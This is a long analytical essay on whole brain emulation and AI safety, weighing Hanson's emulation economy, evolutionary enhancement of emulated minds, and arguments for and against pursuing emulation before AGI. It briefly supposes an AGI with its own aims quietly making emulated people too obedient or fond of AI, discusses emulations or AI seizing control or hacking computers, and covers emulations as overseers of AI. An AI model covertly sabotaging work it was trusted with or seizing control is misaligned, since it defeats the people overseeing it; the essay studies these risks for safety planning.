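A large group isn't automatically a superintelligence. Hanson says that where economists have measured it, research progress seems to grow closer to the square root of the number of researchers. At that rate, a million copies would make progress a thousand times as fast as one. Phil Goetz is more pessimistic in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. Others replied that earlier scientists had already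 made the easy discoveries, which would mean that extra researchers still help. Copies of one person would also tend to miss the same things.

Today's chips could run 2,000 emulated people, about as many as work at a university. Billions of able emulated people who thought quickly and shared their work would much more plausibly count as a collective superintelligence.

### Breeding smarter minds

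A thousand copies of one person might still fail at a problem that needs a better mind. Improving an emulated mind directly would be hard. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. But she points out that evolution improved brains without understanding them, and researchers could do the same by trying variations.

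Shulman suggests starting with education. Researchers could teach thousands or millions of copies of an emulated person in different ways, test them all, and start the next round from the best ones. Then they could change the brain model, imitating the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. Most of these changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and researchers could immediately copy the improved emulations.

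Repeating the process would amount to an evolutionary search:

1. Make many copies of an emulated person and change each one slightly.
2. Give them all difficult problems and score the results.
3. Keep the best few, copy them and change the copies again.

After enough rounds, the winners might be clever enough to improve the search, or to redesign their own minds deliberately. Each improvement would then make the next one easier. This runaway feedback, called an intelligence explosion, could turn an emulation with ordinary human abilities into a quality superintelligence.

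The search could easily change the mind's values. The test rewards only success at mathematics problems, so it wouldn't reveal whether a change that improved someone's concentration had also weakened her sympathy for other people. Binder notes that a small difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, and that common antidepressants alter emotional responses. Making somebody much smarter would presumably take far bigger changes. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

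The kind of person who volunteers could make this worse. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulated people might be unusually willing to take risks. Those who agreed to experiments on their copies would also have to tolerate creating many damaged minds.

Researchers could reduce the danger by going slowly. If each generation had years of subjective time to study the changes before the next round, it might learn how to raise intelligence while leaving values alone. Researchers could also stop once they had minds slightly smarter than any human and let those minds look for a safer method. Either plan works only if nobody else goes faster. Shulman expected competition to discourage such caution, since a group that refused a risky but profitable change might no longer be able to pay for its computers. Over many generations, this could lead to what Bostrom (2004) feared in *The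 Future of Human Evolution*, a complex, intelligent population that had lost most of what people value.

Nobody could afford much evolutionary search among emulated people on present hardware. Testing a generation of 1,000 variants for a month of subjective time would take six days at five times human speed, use half the world's AI chips and cost nearly $6 billion. Intelligence in general is also hard to test quickly, because the problems that matter most can take a researcher months or years. Evolutionary search becomes a serious possibility only when emulated people are cheap and fast, and by then cheap computing may already have produced superintelligent AI.

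### Hanson's emulation economy

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if emulated people became cheap while AI still couldn't do most human work. He considered an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind being copied. As long as a copy could earn more than it cost to run, somebody would lend the money to make one. The copies would compete for the same work, and fees would fall until even the lawyer most willing to work for low pay no longer thought another copy's life would be worth living. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working would be copies of that lawyer.

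By 2016, when he published *The Age of Em*, Hanson had extended this to the whole economy. He told MIT IDE that most emulated people would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would earn barely enough to exist. Many would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. Biological humans would all have to stop working, but would be rich as a group because they would own much of the new economy.

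He also expected that economy to double about every month. According to Alexander's mostly admiring *Book Review* (2016), Hanson based this estimate partly on how long a machine shop today takes to make machines equivalent to its own, which is about one to three months. If firms could copy workers as easily as software, Hanson thought, fact ​ories' output could limit growth more than a shortage of labour.

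The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2016, found this "astoundingly weak". He listed obstacles to growth, such as zoning laws and shortages of natural resources. Biological people would also have to do any essential job that emulated people did badly, and they would work at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulation even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He seems right about at least the early years, because emulated people would need chips more than anything else, and a chip factory takes years to build.

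Whether emulated people could become a collective superintelligence depends partly on how fast the economy grows. Going from 2,000 of them to a billion takes about 19 doublings. If their numbers only kept pace with the economy, that would take about a year and a half at Hanson's rate. If the economy doubled every seven and a half years, twice as fast as it does now, it would take about 140 years, though cheaper chips would shorten that.

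Caplan and Alexander both doubt that the people in this economy would be as recognisably human as Hanson imagined. Caplan argues in his Econlib review that employers would choose to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. Alexander expects employers to adjust the copies' minds as well. They could apply the effect of a stimulant to only the parts of the brain that control attention, with no body to suffer side effects, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. They might also control the brain's reward system directly, so that a worker wanted only to finish the task.

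Hanson wrote in the comments on Caplan's review that controlling emulated workers wouldn't always be easy, and that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. This is a fair answer to people who imagine removing consciousness altogether, but a weaker one to Alexander, whose examples extend what drugs can already do.

Caplan also thought biological humans would be less secure than Hanson hoped. If emulated people live through millennia in each calendar year, even a half per cent chance per generation that they seize human property compounds to about 40 per cent a year. That figure requires around 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance would still be 18 per cent. Caplan, however, expected emulated workers to be docile and pose no serious threat.

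### How soon AI would follow

Salamon doesn't think a world run by emulated people could last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so she expects the period to end either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research.

Hanson agrees that the period would be short by the calendar, perhaps a year or two. But he thinks it would feel very long to the people in it, for the following reasons:

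1. At past rates of progress, human-level AI needs about three centuries. The world economy doubles roughly every 15 years, so that is 20 doublings.
2. If emulated people arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain.
3. If their economy doubles every month, ten doublings take ten months.
4. At 1,000 times human speed, ten months contain more than 800 subjective years.

The argument assumes that AI research keeps the same pace relative to the rest of the economy. Emulated people would speed up AI, but also other kinds of innovation. Hanson accepts that researchers could learn something useful for AI by examining emulated brains. He puts the gain at less than a factor of two, which would still leave five doublings and about five subjective centuries. He also thinks the period could be longer than ten doublings. If half the growth came from making more emulated people, AI would advance only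 half as far with each doubling.

Some critics answer that people could put far more effort into AI than into anything else. If AI went from a thousand researchers of today's average ability to a million who were each 100 times as good and ran a million times as fast, progress would be 100 billion times as fast, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

One of Hanson's replies is that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but that doesn't help him much. Even if progress grew only with the square root of effort, three centuries of work would take about eight hours. His better reply is that nobody could pay for such a project early on, because a million people running a million times as fast would cost at least as much as a trillion running at normal speed.

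A much smaller project could still shorten the period. If AI had 150 years of work left and the same number of researchers did it at 1,000 times their former speed, they would finish in under two months, provided their computers kept up. But AI research probably wouldn't speed up as much as its researchers did. A training run that took a month would feel like 83 years to someone thinking 1,000 times as fast. Emulating the researchers would also leave fewer chips for their experiments. At Binder's central estimate, emulating one researcher at normal speed would take 20,000 H100s that could otherwise train an AI.

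The length of the period depends even more on how close AI already is when emulated people arrive. Hanson's three centuries now look much too long. If AI were only ten years away at the pace before emulation, it would arrive after two-thirds of an economic doubling. At Hanson's growth rate, that would take 20 days, or about 55 subjective years. If AGI came before emulation, as most forecasts suggest, the economy Hanson described would probably never start.

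## The argument that emulation first would be safer

In most forecasts, AGI arrives first, so anyone who wanted emulated people to come first would have to speed up emulation, slow down AI or do both. Some researchers think this would be worth a lot of effort, because they expect superintelligent AI to turn out better in a world that already has emulated people. Salamon and Shulman make this case in their joint talk, which Salamon gave.

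She begins with AI, which worries her because a mind with goals changes the world to suit them, and a smarter mind can change it more. Most changes that large would kill humans. Values differ sharply even among animals, and the range of possible AI values seems much larger, so she compares designing a powerful AI that would spare humanity to threading a needle.

Salamon thinks history will end up in one of four lasting states: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion that people control, or one that they don't. She doesn't expect a world of emulated people to last, but she thinks passing through one first would probably improve humanity's chances.

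### Starting with human values

AI developers have to give a system human values, whereas an emulated person would already have the original person's values. For this reason, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulations as "human-aligned", meaning that they would share human aims. The report covers a meeting near Oxford held by the institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology. At the next year's meeting in Berkeley, one group called emulations "aligned by default", according to Rao's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024).

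The obvious reply is that humans don't reliably share each other's aims. The blog post *3. Uploading* makes this point, and 80,000 Hours notes in its profile of brain emulation that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Salamon conceded this in her talk by showing a picture of marching soldiers.

How much this matters depends on how many different people are among the first emulations. Suppose that one volunteer in a hundred would abuse great power, and nobody can tell which one. If a company makes a million copies of a single volunteer, there is a 1 per cent chance that all million would abuse their power. If it emulates a hundred different volunteers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would, but the others could probably restrain them, as people do now with laws and police. They could do so only if nobody gets far ahead of the rest in copies or speed.

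The copy also has to be accurate. A few drinks slightly change how some of the brain's receptors respond, and this may make a person reckless or aggressive even though her memories are intact. An emulation with a small error in its model of those receptors might be like that all the time. Other errors, such as getting the hormones that regulate emotion slightly wrong, might produce something like a mental illness. Serious errors would be easier to catch, because they would probably cause seizures or hallucinations.

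Researchers could compare an emulation with the volunteer who was scanned. They could test her judgement and temper before the scan, then ask her family whether the emulation seemed different. AI developers have no original to check against. But even a perfect copy would be in very unfamiliar circumstances, and 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive them.

### A known quantity

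Salamon also argues that society could prepare for emulated people because it already knows roughly what people are like. Governments could adapt contracts, background checks and criminal law before anybody scanned a brain. It's much harder to prepare for a new kind of AI before anyone has seen how it behaves.

80,000 Hours similarly suggests that emulations might be easier to interpret than other AI, since people have long experience of understanding human minds. But that experience is mostly of behaviour, and none of it is of a person with 10,000 copies. An emulation copies a brain in software, and could run without anybody understanding how its higher levels work. Being able to inspect every simulated neuron might not solve this, since AI developers can already inspect every number in a language model and still struggle to explain what it does.

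According to 80,000 Hours, another advantage of emulation is advance warning, because researchers would almost certainly emulate simple animals before people. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the first human emulation would come about a decade after the first mouse emulation. If AGI came first and did the work, Binder's estimates imply a gap of only a few months.

Restarting people from saved copies would also let an employer learn exactly how someone behaved in a particular job before giving it to her, which is impossible with biological workers. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. This practice could make a group more predictable than its members, but it would also give whoever ran it almost complete control over them. She concedes that moral objections might rule it out.

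### What a four-year lead would buy

Developers in a race to build AI have a reason to skip safety work. Salamon imagines a leader far enough ahead to do that work anyway, as the United States was when it built the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If the leader reaches emulation first and can run people at S times human speed, a lead of L years becomes L × S subjective years. With a four-year lead and a speed-up factor of 1,000, emulated researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to make AI safe. At five times human speed, the limit Binder gives for present computers, they would have 20 subjective years.

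Twenty years is a much more ordinary advantage. Five times as many biological researchers could work the same number of hours in the four years, and at today's prices they would cost far less. The extra speed would help mainly with problems where each idea depends on the one before, since adding people does little for those and could not provide 4,000 years of that kind of thought.

Both figures also leave out the time researchers spend waiting for computers. Much safety research involves training AI systems and seeing what they do, and a faster researcher still has to wait for the results. As with AI's help in laboratory work, the steps that nobody can speed up limit the gain. The table shows how many years' worth of ordinary research the team could do in four years, depending on how much of that research is waiting that can't be sped up.

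| Share of the work spent waiting | Years of research at 5 times human speed | Years of research at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4,000 |
| 10 per cent | 14 | 40 |
| 50 per cent | 6.7 | 8 |

The argument depends less on extreme speeds than Salamon's example suggests, but mostly because extreme speeds would add so little. A team that needed experiments half the time would at best double its output, although one that could make AI safe by mathematics alone would gain enormously.

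Salamon thinks slow computers are partly an advantage. She quotes a joke by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Faster computers would also speed up emulated people, so the AI programs they were studying wouldn't seem to them to get any faster. This would help them monitor programs that improved only because of hardware, but not programs that were better designed, because a new way of training AI doesn't make a brain model run faster.

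The leader would also have to spend the time on safety. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster too, so their employer would have to hold them back while rivals caught up. Salamon suggests that emulated people might be more cautious than we are, since they could live indefinitely and would have seen technology transform their own lives. That may be true of later ones, but the first might be less cautious than most people, since they would have volunteered for a scan that destroyed their brains.

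### Emulated people as supervisors of AI

In later versions of the argument, emulated people have the more modest job of supervising AI that others have built. According to the Foresight Institute's 2023 report, they could rate an AI system's answers during training, and an algorithm would adjust the system to earn better ratings. They could also help supervise AI systems whose work has become too large or complicated for biological people to check.

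If emulated people were cheap to run, a developer could ask a trusted one to review every important decision an AI system made, at any hour, and could copy her when there was too much work for one reviewer. A biological reviewer would be too slow to check most of these decisions.

By Binder's estimate, though, an emulated reviewer would cost about 200 times as much as a biological one. The chips that ran her could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading language model, and she could read only a tiny fraction of what they produced. She would be more useful for rare, serious decisions.

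Emulated people could also make AI less dangerous without supervising it. AI systems would not be the only minds that could copy themselves or think at high speed, so it would be harder for them to overpower everybody else. Firms might invest less in AI if emulated workers could already do much of the work they wanted done. But an economy with many emulated people would probably grow faster. If AI's share of spending halved while the economy grew fourfold, spending on AI would still double. Firms would also have reasons to prefer AI, since it needs no rest and did not evolve to find other things more interesting than work.

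### A working specimen of human values

An emulation could also help researchers learn what human values are and how a brain produces them, because it would allow experiments that are impossible on a living brain. Researchers could watch an emulated person decide whether to help a stranger, restore her to her state before the decision, switch off one circuit and watch her decide again. If they learned how sympathy works, AI developers might be able to build something similar into their systems.

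Rao describes several projects with this aim. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio wants to use connectomics to find the circuits behind social instincts. Logan Collins, who is developing a faster way to image brains with X-rays, hopes it will help explain empathy and motivation. Both projects could produce results without a complete emulation. The workshop's participants also listed the danger that a machine might learn to understand people's feelings without sharing them, which would make it very good at manipulation.

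Another proposal is to use a person as the standard for an AI's behaviour. A person's values may be too intricate to summarise. If so, the only reliable way to learn what she would approve of is to let her, or an accurate model of her, think about it. The forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests training an AI to imitate a particular human, which wouldn't require a brain scan.

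According to the post, the main obstacle is keeping the outside world out of the training. If the person being imitated keeps getting messages that the AI can't see, the AI has to predict both the messages and the person. Its training would therefore need a very carefully controlled environment, and the author isn't sure how hard that would be. An emulation would make it easier, because researchers could record everything that reached its senses.

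Even a perfect emulation would reflect only one person's values. Researchers would have to choose whom to copy, and careful thinkers might hold views that most people reject. The emulated person might also reach different conclusions depending on what they read first.

The emulation being studied would probably also be a person with rights. Robert Long, a philosopher who spoke at the 2023 workshop, presented emulations as an easy case for moral concern about digital minds because they are so much like humans. If he is right, switching off an emulation's sympathy to see what happens is an experiment on a human subject, and deleting the emulation afterwards is worse than the experiment itself.

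### How values could change

Emulations that started with human values might not keep them. Their values could change over a long life, through competition between different people's copies, or because somebody changed them deliberately.

The more time an emulated team gained, the less anyone could rely on it to keep its original values. A researcher who worked through all of Salamon's 4,000 years would live more than thirty times as long as anyone has, and nobody knows what that would do to a person. People usually approve of how their values have changed, but they judge the change by their new values. At five times human speed, the researcher would instead live through 20 years, and we know fairly well what 20 years does to people.

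Resetting offers a partial solution. If the team's employer restarted everyone from the original scan every 20 subjective years, 4,000 years would take 200 generations, and each would begin with the same values. Each generation would have to pass on its discoveries in writing, and would spend longer reading than the last. The employer would also choose whose values to keep. Salamon points out that a "Big Brother" government could use resets to keep its subjects' goals from changing.

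Competition could change a population's values even if nobody in it changed their mind. Suppose that 1 per cent of emulated people are happy to be copied whenever it pays, so their numbers double every month. The rest are choosier, and their numbers double every two months. After a year the first group makes up 39 per cent of the population, and early in the fourteenth month it becomes the majority. Hanson wrote in 1994 that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. He expected most emulated people to value life even when it was hard or short.

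Maria Avramidou of Oxford also applied evolutionary theory to emulated people at the 2024 workshop, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Which values spread depends on the environment, and people can shape the environment. A law that limited copying, for example, would remove most of the first group's advantage. It would have to apply everywhere, though, or the people who most wanted copies would move.

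Some emulated people might also try to take control. Salamon warns that copies of a single person could do so by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking their computers. Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, but an emulated dictator would never age or die. 80,000 Hours therefore lists permanent totalitarianism among the worst outcomes. AI that obeyed one ruler could produce something similar, so this risk is a stronger reason to be careful with both technologies than to prefer AI.

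### Stolen computers and stolen people

Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risk depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They think emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Today's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulated people. If computing became 200 times cheaper, the same spending would buy enough to run 400,000, and all of them could start work as soon as somebody produced the first good scan.

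Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulated people at the start. This conflicts somewhat with their first point, since a larger starting population would also have more sudden effects. But any one person's copies might find it harder to dominate a mixed group.

Eckersley and Sandberg's main concern is computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, emulated people have to earn or borrow money to make more copies of themselves, which limits how fast their numbers grow. If processors are easy to steal, a small group could break into other people's data centres and copy itself into an enormous workforce, or an army, before anyone could respond. They expect that this would destabilise relations between countries.

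Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, openness looks safer, presumably because many groups could use the technology and none would get far ahead. If they can't, openness could help thieves use stolen processors. In 2014 Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and open-source software, because they saw some reason to think computers could be made secure. AI that finds software flaws now helps both attackers and defenders, so their judgement needs reassessing.

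Open research would also undermine Salamon's best example, in which a project uses a four-year lead to do thousands of subjective years of safety research. The lead lasts only until rivals can copy the leader's work, so a project that published everything would lose most of its head start. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher at the 2023 workshop, stressed the need to keep technical insights confidential. An open project could still produce emulated supervisors or a specimen of human values.

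A thief could also steal a copy of an emulated person. The owner of a private computer could force the copy to work, or make thousands more and torture them, and the original might never find out. Some people consider this reason enough to oppose emulation altogether.

At present, stealing and running a copy of an emulated person would be hard to hide. Copying the 3.5 petabytes of data at a gigabyte a second takes about 40 days, and the thief would then need thousands of the best AI chips to run the copy. Cheaper computers would gradually remove that protection. Emulated people would therefore have a strong reason to support inspections of large computers, which would also help governments control dangerous AI.

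### If AGI comes first

According to the Foresight Institute's 2023 report, the strategy depends on three conditions: AGI is not too close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and that effort does not create other serious risks.

The idea was already being discussed in 2019, when Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, held a workshop on it. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises the workshop. By 2023 many people expected AGI much sooner, which made the idea seem more urgent but less likely to work. Thiergart told the Oxford meeting that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

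Some speakers thought emulation could progress just as fast. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years and said that a scan of every synapse could cost less than $100 million. Schons's estimate for the first human connectome is about 1,000 times that. In Berkeley a year later, participants guessed that a detailed human emulation would take about ten years and $2 billion to $4 billion. Rao warns that such figures are ballpark estimates. His report includes estimates of seven and twenty years for a cheaper kind of human model, trained on recordings of the brain and behaviour.

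Much less money was available. The best projects at the 2023 workshop won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. By 2024 the institute was planning a $1 million prize for a model of a mouse brain and had proposed a $20 million programme of grants and prizes. That could pay for useful experiments, but it falls far short of the effort the second condition requires.

If AGI arrives first, emulation would not provide Salamon's accelerated head start. Emulated people would also come too late to supervise the first AGI's training or to make building it less attractive. Their human values would still be worth having, but emulated people would join a world that already contained other minds able to copy themselves and think quickly.

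The usefulness of emulations would then depend on whether people still controlled the AI. If people did, emulated people could help supervise the next, more capable systems, and researchers could still use an emulation to study human values. Rao's report suggests that emulation could let humans keep up with AI in the longer run. Work on computer security and on the rights of digital minds would be useful whether emulation or AI came first.

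Salamon raises the possibility that people will develop AGI before brain emulation, and that they will be able to partly control it but won't trust it to design its own successor. They could then have the AGI develop brain emulation and let emulated people build the more advanced AI. Binder estimates that they would need to delay superintelligence for six months to more than a year while the AGI did the work.

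Researchers would also have to trust the AGI with the brain model. An AGI with aims of its own could make emulated people slightly too obedient or too fond of AI, and a small error in the rules for learning might go unnoticed for weeks. To catch such an error, researchers would need their own measurements of how real neurons behave, from experiments that the AGI hadn't designed or run. Emulation research done before AGI could supply some of those measurements.

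## The argument that pursuing emulation adds danger or wastes effort

Someone who thinks emulated people would make the world safer could still oppose research into emulation. The research might give AI developers useful emulations of parts of a brain long before anyone can emulate a whole one. If emulation succeeded, humanity would have to get through the arrival of emulated people and then of superintelligent AI. The money donors could realistically offer might also be too little to change anything.

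### Why Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI last

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous of the three main paths to AGI. Eth (2017) explains why in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Engineers designing an AI from scratch can try to keep its structure clean, which should make it easier to give it the values they choose. An AI that borrows from the brain would be messier and would lack a human's compassion. An emulation might be messier still, but it would have the compassion and other values of the person who was scanned.

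Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the brain. Safety falls at first as the design gets messier, then rises steeply once the design is close enough to a real brain to contain human values. On his curve, emulation ends up safer than AI built from scratch. The curve is a sketch of his expectations and isn't based on data.

One part of the ranking is outdated, because Bostrom and Eth pictured AI built from scratch as fairly tidy, and today's trained language models are not. Brain-inspired AI may therefore no longer be much less tidy than AI built from scratch.

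Emulation research could lead to brain-inspired AI, since an AI developer might need only one good part of the brain. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that a crude emulation, a "distorted human-ish mind", would probably come before a faithful one. He expected the work to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before that. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, lists this link as a reason to be wary of promoting emulation.

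### The case that emulation research does net harm

The forum post that puts the danger zone between 5 and 95 per cent of the way to an emulation has the fullest version of this argument. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be a great help, because an emulated person could make herself more intelligent and then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. The trouble is what happens first:

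1. To be that useful, an emulated person must have some ability that the best AI lacks, such as a better way of forming new ideas.
2. Researchers will get that ability running on a computer before they have copied everything that makes a person humane.
3. AI developers, who have far more money and engineers, can then take the ability, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes.

For example, somebody could take the model of the cortex from a mouse emulation, make it many times bigger and train it as AI developers train other networks. The emulation's makers would have seen it as a safe rehearsal, since a mouse could not take over the world.

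The author considers several ways to avoid this and doubts them all. A secret project would have to keep its methods from leaking for many years, through every change of staff. Leaving out the rules for learning would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model, but the model might then behave like a person for only about 30 seconds, making it about as useful as a language model. A team could also use machine learning to fill in whatever it couldn't measure, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole model performed well. But parts that work are much easier to find than parts that work the way a human's do, so the model would become more capable and less human. The team would also have shown AI developers how to do the same.

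The author cites AI safety research as a precedent. Some safety researchers published ideas about how advanced AI might work, and the author thinks this sped up AI without solving the safety problem. There are also organizations ready to use whatever emulation research finds. A company called Flourish has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". Astera Neuro has a similar plan.

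The argument depends heavily on its first step. If AI already matches what an emulated person could do, AI developers would learn little from a half-finished emulation, but a finished one would also be less useful. An emulation that could do more good is likely to have more dangerous parts, and each AI advance not based on the brain reduces both the good and the danger. The author also describes these opinions as recent and claims no expertise in neuroscience.

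Critics of the post have pointed out that a perfect record of a mind doesn't explain how it works, just as the numbers inside a language model don't explain how the model works. This is a good reply to the fear that a brain scan would reveal how thought works, but someone who wanted to enlarge and train a working model of a cortex might not need to understand how it works.

### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

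Eth agrees that the danger exists and says people should speed up emulation only if they can do so without making brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. He suggests developing nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to enter a living brain and record what happens inside its cells and synapses.

Eth argues that emulation needs such probes because so much of the brain's work happens inside individual neurons, in their branches as well as their cell bodies. Destructive scans don't show activity, electrodes record too few cells, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought combining scans with dish experiments might be enough, but Eth is very doubtful.

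Brain-inspired AI could probably do without the probes, because its designers can replace anything they don't understand with an algorithm of their own. Better probes should therefore help emulation more. They would also help brain-inspired AI relative to AI built from scratch, which is a possible drawback, but Eth argues that this might not change which of those two arrives first. Suppose that brain-inspired AI would arrive three years before emulation and 20 years after AI built from scratch. If probes moved emulation forward five years relative to brain-inspired AI, emulation would arrive first of the two. If they also moved brain-inspired AI forward five years relative to AI built from scratch, it would still arrive 15 years later.

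The timing argument is sound within its limits, but on today's forecasts it suggests that the probes would have little effect on which kind of AGI comes first. In this example, emulation moves from 23 years behind AI built from scratch to 13 years behind. Probes that could watch synapses change in a living brain would also record how brains learn, which may be what designers of brain-inspired AI most want to know. Eth's preference for building safeguards over slowing risky research is easier to accept. Few people work on safeguards, so each newcomer adds more, and if only cautious researchers stop doing risky research, less cautious ones will continue it without them.

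### Byrnes's defence of mapping the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, would support a different part of emulation research. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that maps of the brain's wiring help with AI safety more than they help anybody build AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable.)

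His argument starts from a theory about how the brain divides its work. The cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, which he thinks explain most of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts that he thinks give rise to morality. He wants researchers to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If they understand the algorithms first, engineers will have a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

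A connectome should help researchers understand the regions behind the drives, but it wouldn't help much with the cortex. Wiring in the cortex is mostly the result of what an animal has learned, so mapping it is like reading a trained network's weights to find out how somebody trained it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively for decades, and a bigger map would add little. The regions behind the drives contain perhaps a few thousand separate groups of neurons, each with its own job. Byrnes says researchers carefully work out about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate it would take centuries to work out them all. A connectome wouldn't explain the groups, but it would show which ones to study first.

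Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing maps of mammalian brain tissue omit the deep structures that matter most for reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which changes how the models behave but may not change their internal goals. Marblestone and Payne think mapping the missing circuits could suggest better training signals.

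Byrnes agrees, though he says he holds the view weakly, that a project described only as emulation research would probably do harm. He also thinks that understanding the cortex first would spoil emulation, since the copies might be as clever as their originals but have the wrong drives. But if researchers already had a complete human connectome when they worked out how the cortex learns, emulation and brain-inspired AI might become possible at nearly the same time. With secrecy and luck, that could allow a few years in which only emulation existed.

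Many neuroscientists would dispute parts of Byrnes's own theory of the brain, but the long failure to emulate the worm suggests that the claim about wiring is plausible. He disagrees with the net-harm argument mostly on strategy. Its author wants to delay AGI as long as possible and suspects that research safe enough to publish avoids the hard part of the problem. Byrnes thinks AGI is coming sooner or later, so research that is likely enough to help with safety is worth some risk of hastening it.

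### Would emulation research speed up AI by much?

In his memo, Binder tries to quantify the harm, estimating that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.

Suppose AGI is N years away, neuroscience supplies a fraction f of the progress towards it, and the world spends S dollars a year on the kinds of neuroscience that might help AI. Neuroscience as a whole then brings AGI forward by roughly f × N years. A donor who spends M dollars buys a share M/(S × N) of that work. Multiplying the two gives

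f × M/S years

and N drops out. If AGI is further away, the donor's money is a smaller share of the total, but neuroscience also has longer to contribute.

Binder's central figures are 3 per cent for f and 7 per cent for M/S. Their product is 0.21 per cent of a year, or 0.8 days. His low figures give about 0.2 days and his high ones about 4 days.

The 3 per cent is a judgement, and Binder thinks the most likely value is zero. AI companies spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research, while relevant neuroscience gets $2 billion to $4 billion. If neuroscience contributed much more than its 2 per cent share of the money, he argues, the companies would be foolish not to pay for more of it. His high figure of 10 per cent comes from the possibility of a sudden breakthrough. A 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saved five years would save an average of one year in ten.

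The calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. According to the net-harm argument, emulation research helps AI more, because it aims to get the brain's abilities into a computer and most neuroscience doesn't. If it were 100 times as useful to AI, the acceleration would be about two and a half months. The estimate of 0.8 days is also an average, so it is compatible with a rare disaster, such as a chance of about one in 2,400 of bringing AGI forward by five years.

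Binder also estimated the effect of only a fairly small donation. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by over two months, and a programme would have to be at least that big to have any hope of beating AI. For research on today's scale, though, his estimate is reassuring unless emulation is a far richer source of AI ideas than neuroscience has been so far.

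### Two dangerous transitions

Even if emulated people arrived first, the world would probably still have to face AI built from scratch, as Salamon and Shulman themselves expect. Bostrom's objection, as Eth reports it, is that AI built from scratch will eventually be the most powerful kind, because a brain's structure limits what an emulation can become. Humanity therefore has to survive the arrival of that AI whichever comes first. If AI comes first, emulation may still follow, but the more powerful technology will already be here and the main danger will have passed. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive the dangers of emulation and then those of AI.

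Whether the extra danger is worth it depends on three probabilities. Let q be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives without emulated people, p the chance that the arrival of emulated people causes one, and r the chance that AI causes one afterwards. The total risk with emulation first is

p + (1 − p) × r

which is lower than q only if r is less than (q − p)/(1 − p).

In the table's illustration, the arrival of emulated people carries a 5 per cent risk. None of the figures is a forecast.

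| Risk from AI without emulated people | Risk from AI afterwards must be below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 5% | 0% | Cannot pay for itself |

Somebody who thinks AI is very likely to end badly could find emulation worth pursuing even if emulated people would help only a little, while somebody who thinks AI is fairly safe should want to avoid the extra transition. This fits Bostrom's conclusion, as *Superintelligence 27* summarizes it, that promoting emulation looks better to people who are pessimistic about controlling AI.

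The claimed benefits of emulated people, such as the time a leading team would gain to make AI safe, are reasons r might be lower than q. Eth adds that if a team of exceptionally able emulated people couldn't make AI safe, biological people would be even less likely to. But he notes that Hanson's emulation economy would be far more competitive than ours, which could tempt firms to skip safety work.

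Eth expects p to be small because the world already holds billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over, and because the brain's messiness should make an emulation hard to improve quickly. That is reasonable for the first few emulations, but less so for a million fast copies of one person. Bostrom was less sure that emulation would bring slower change, and he worried that slower change would leave several competing powers in charge. He thought developing emulation first would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but couldn't say whether it would lower the total risk. 80,000 Hours also warns that the total risk could be higher.

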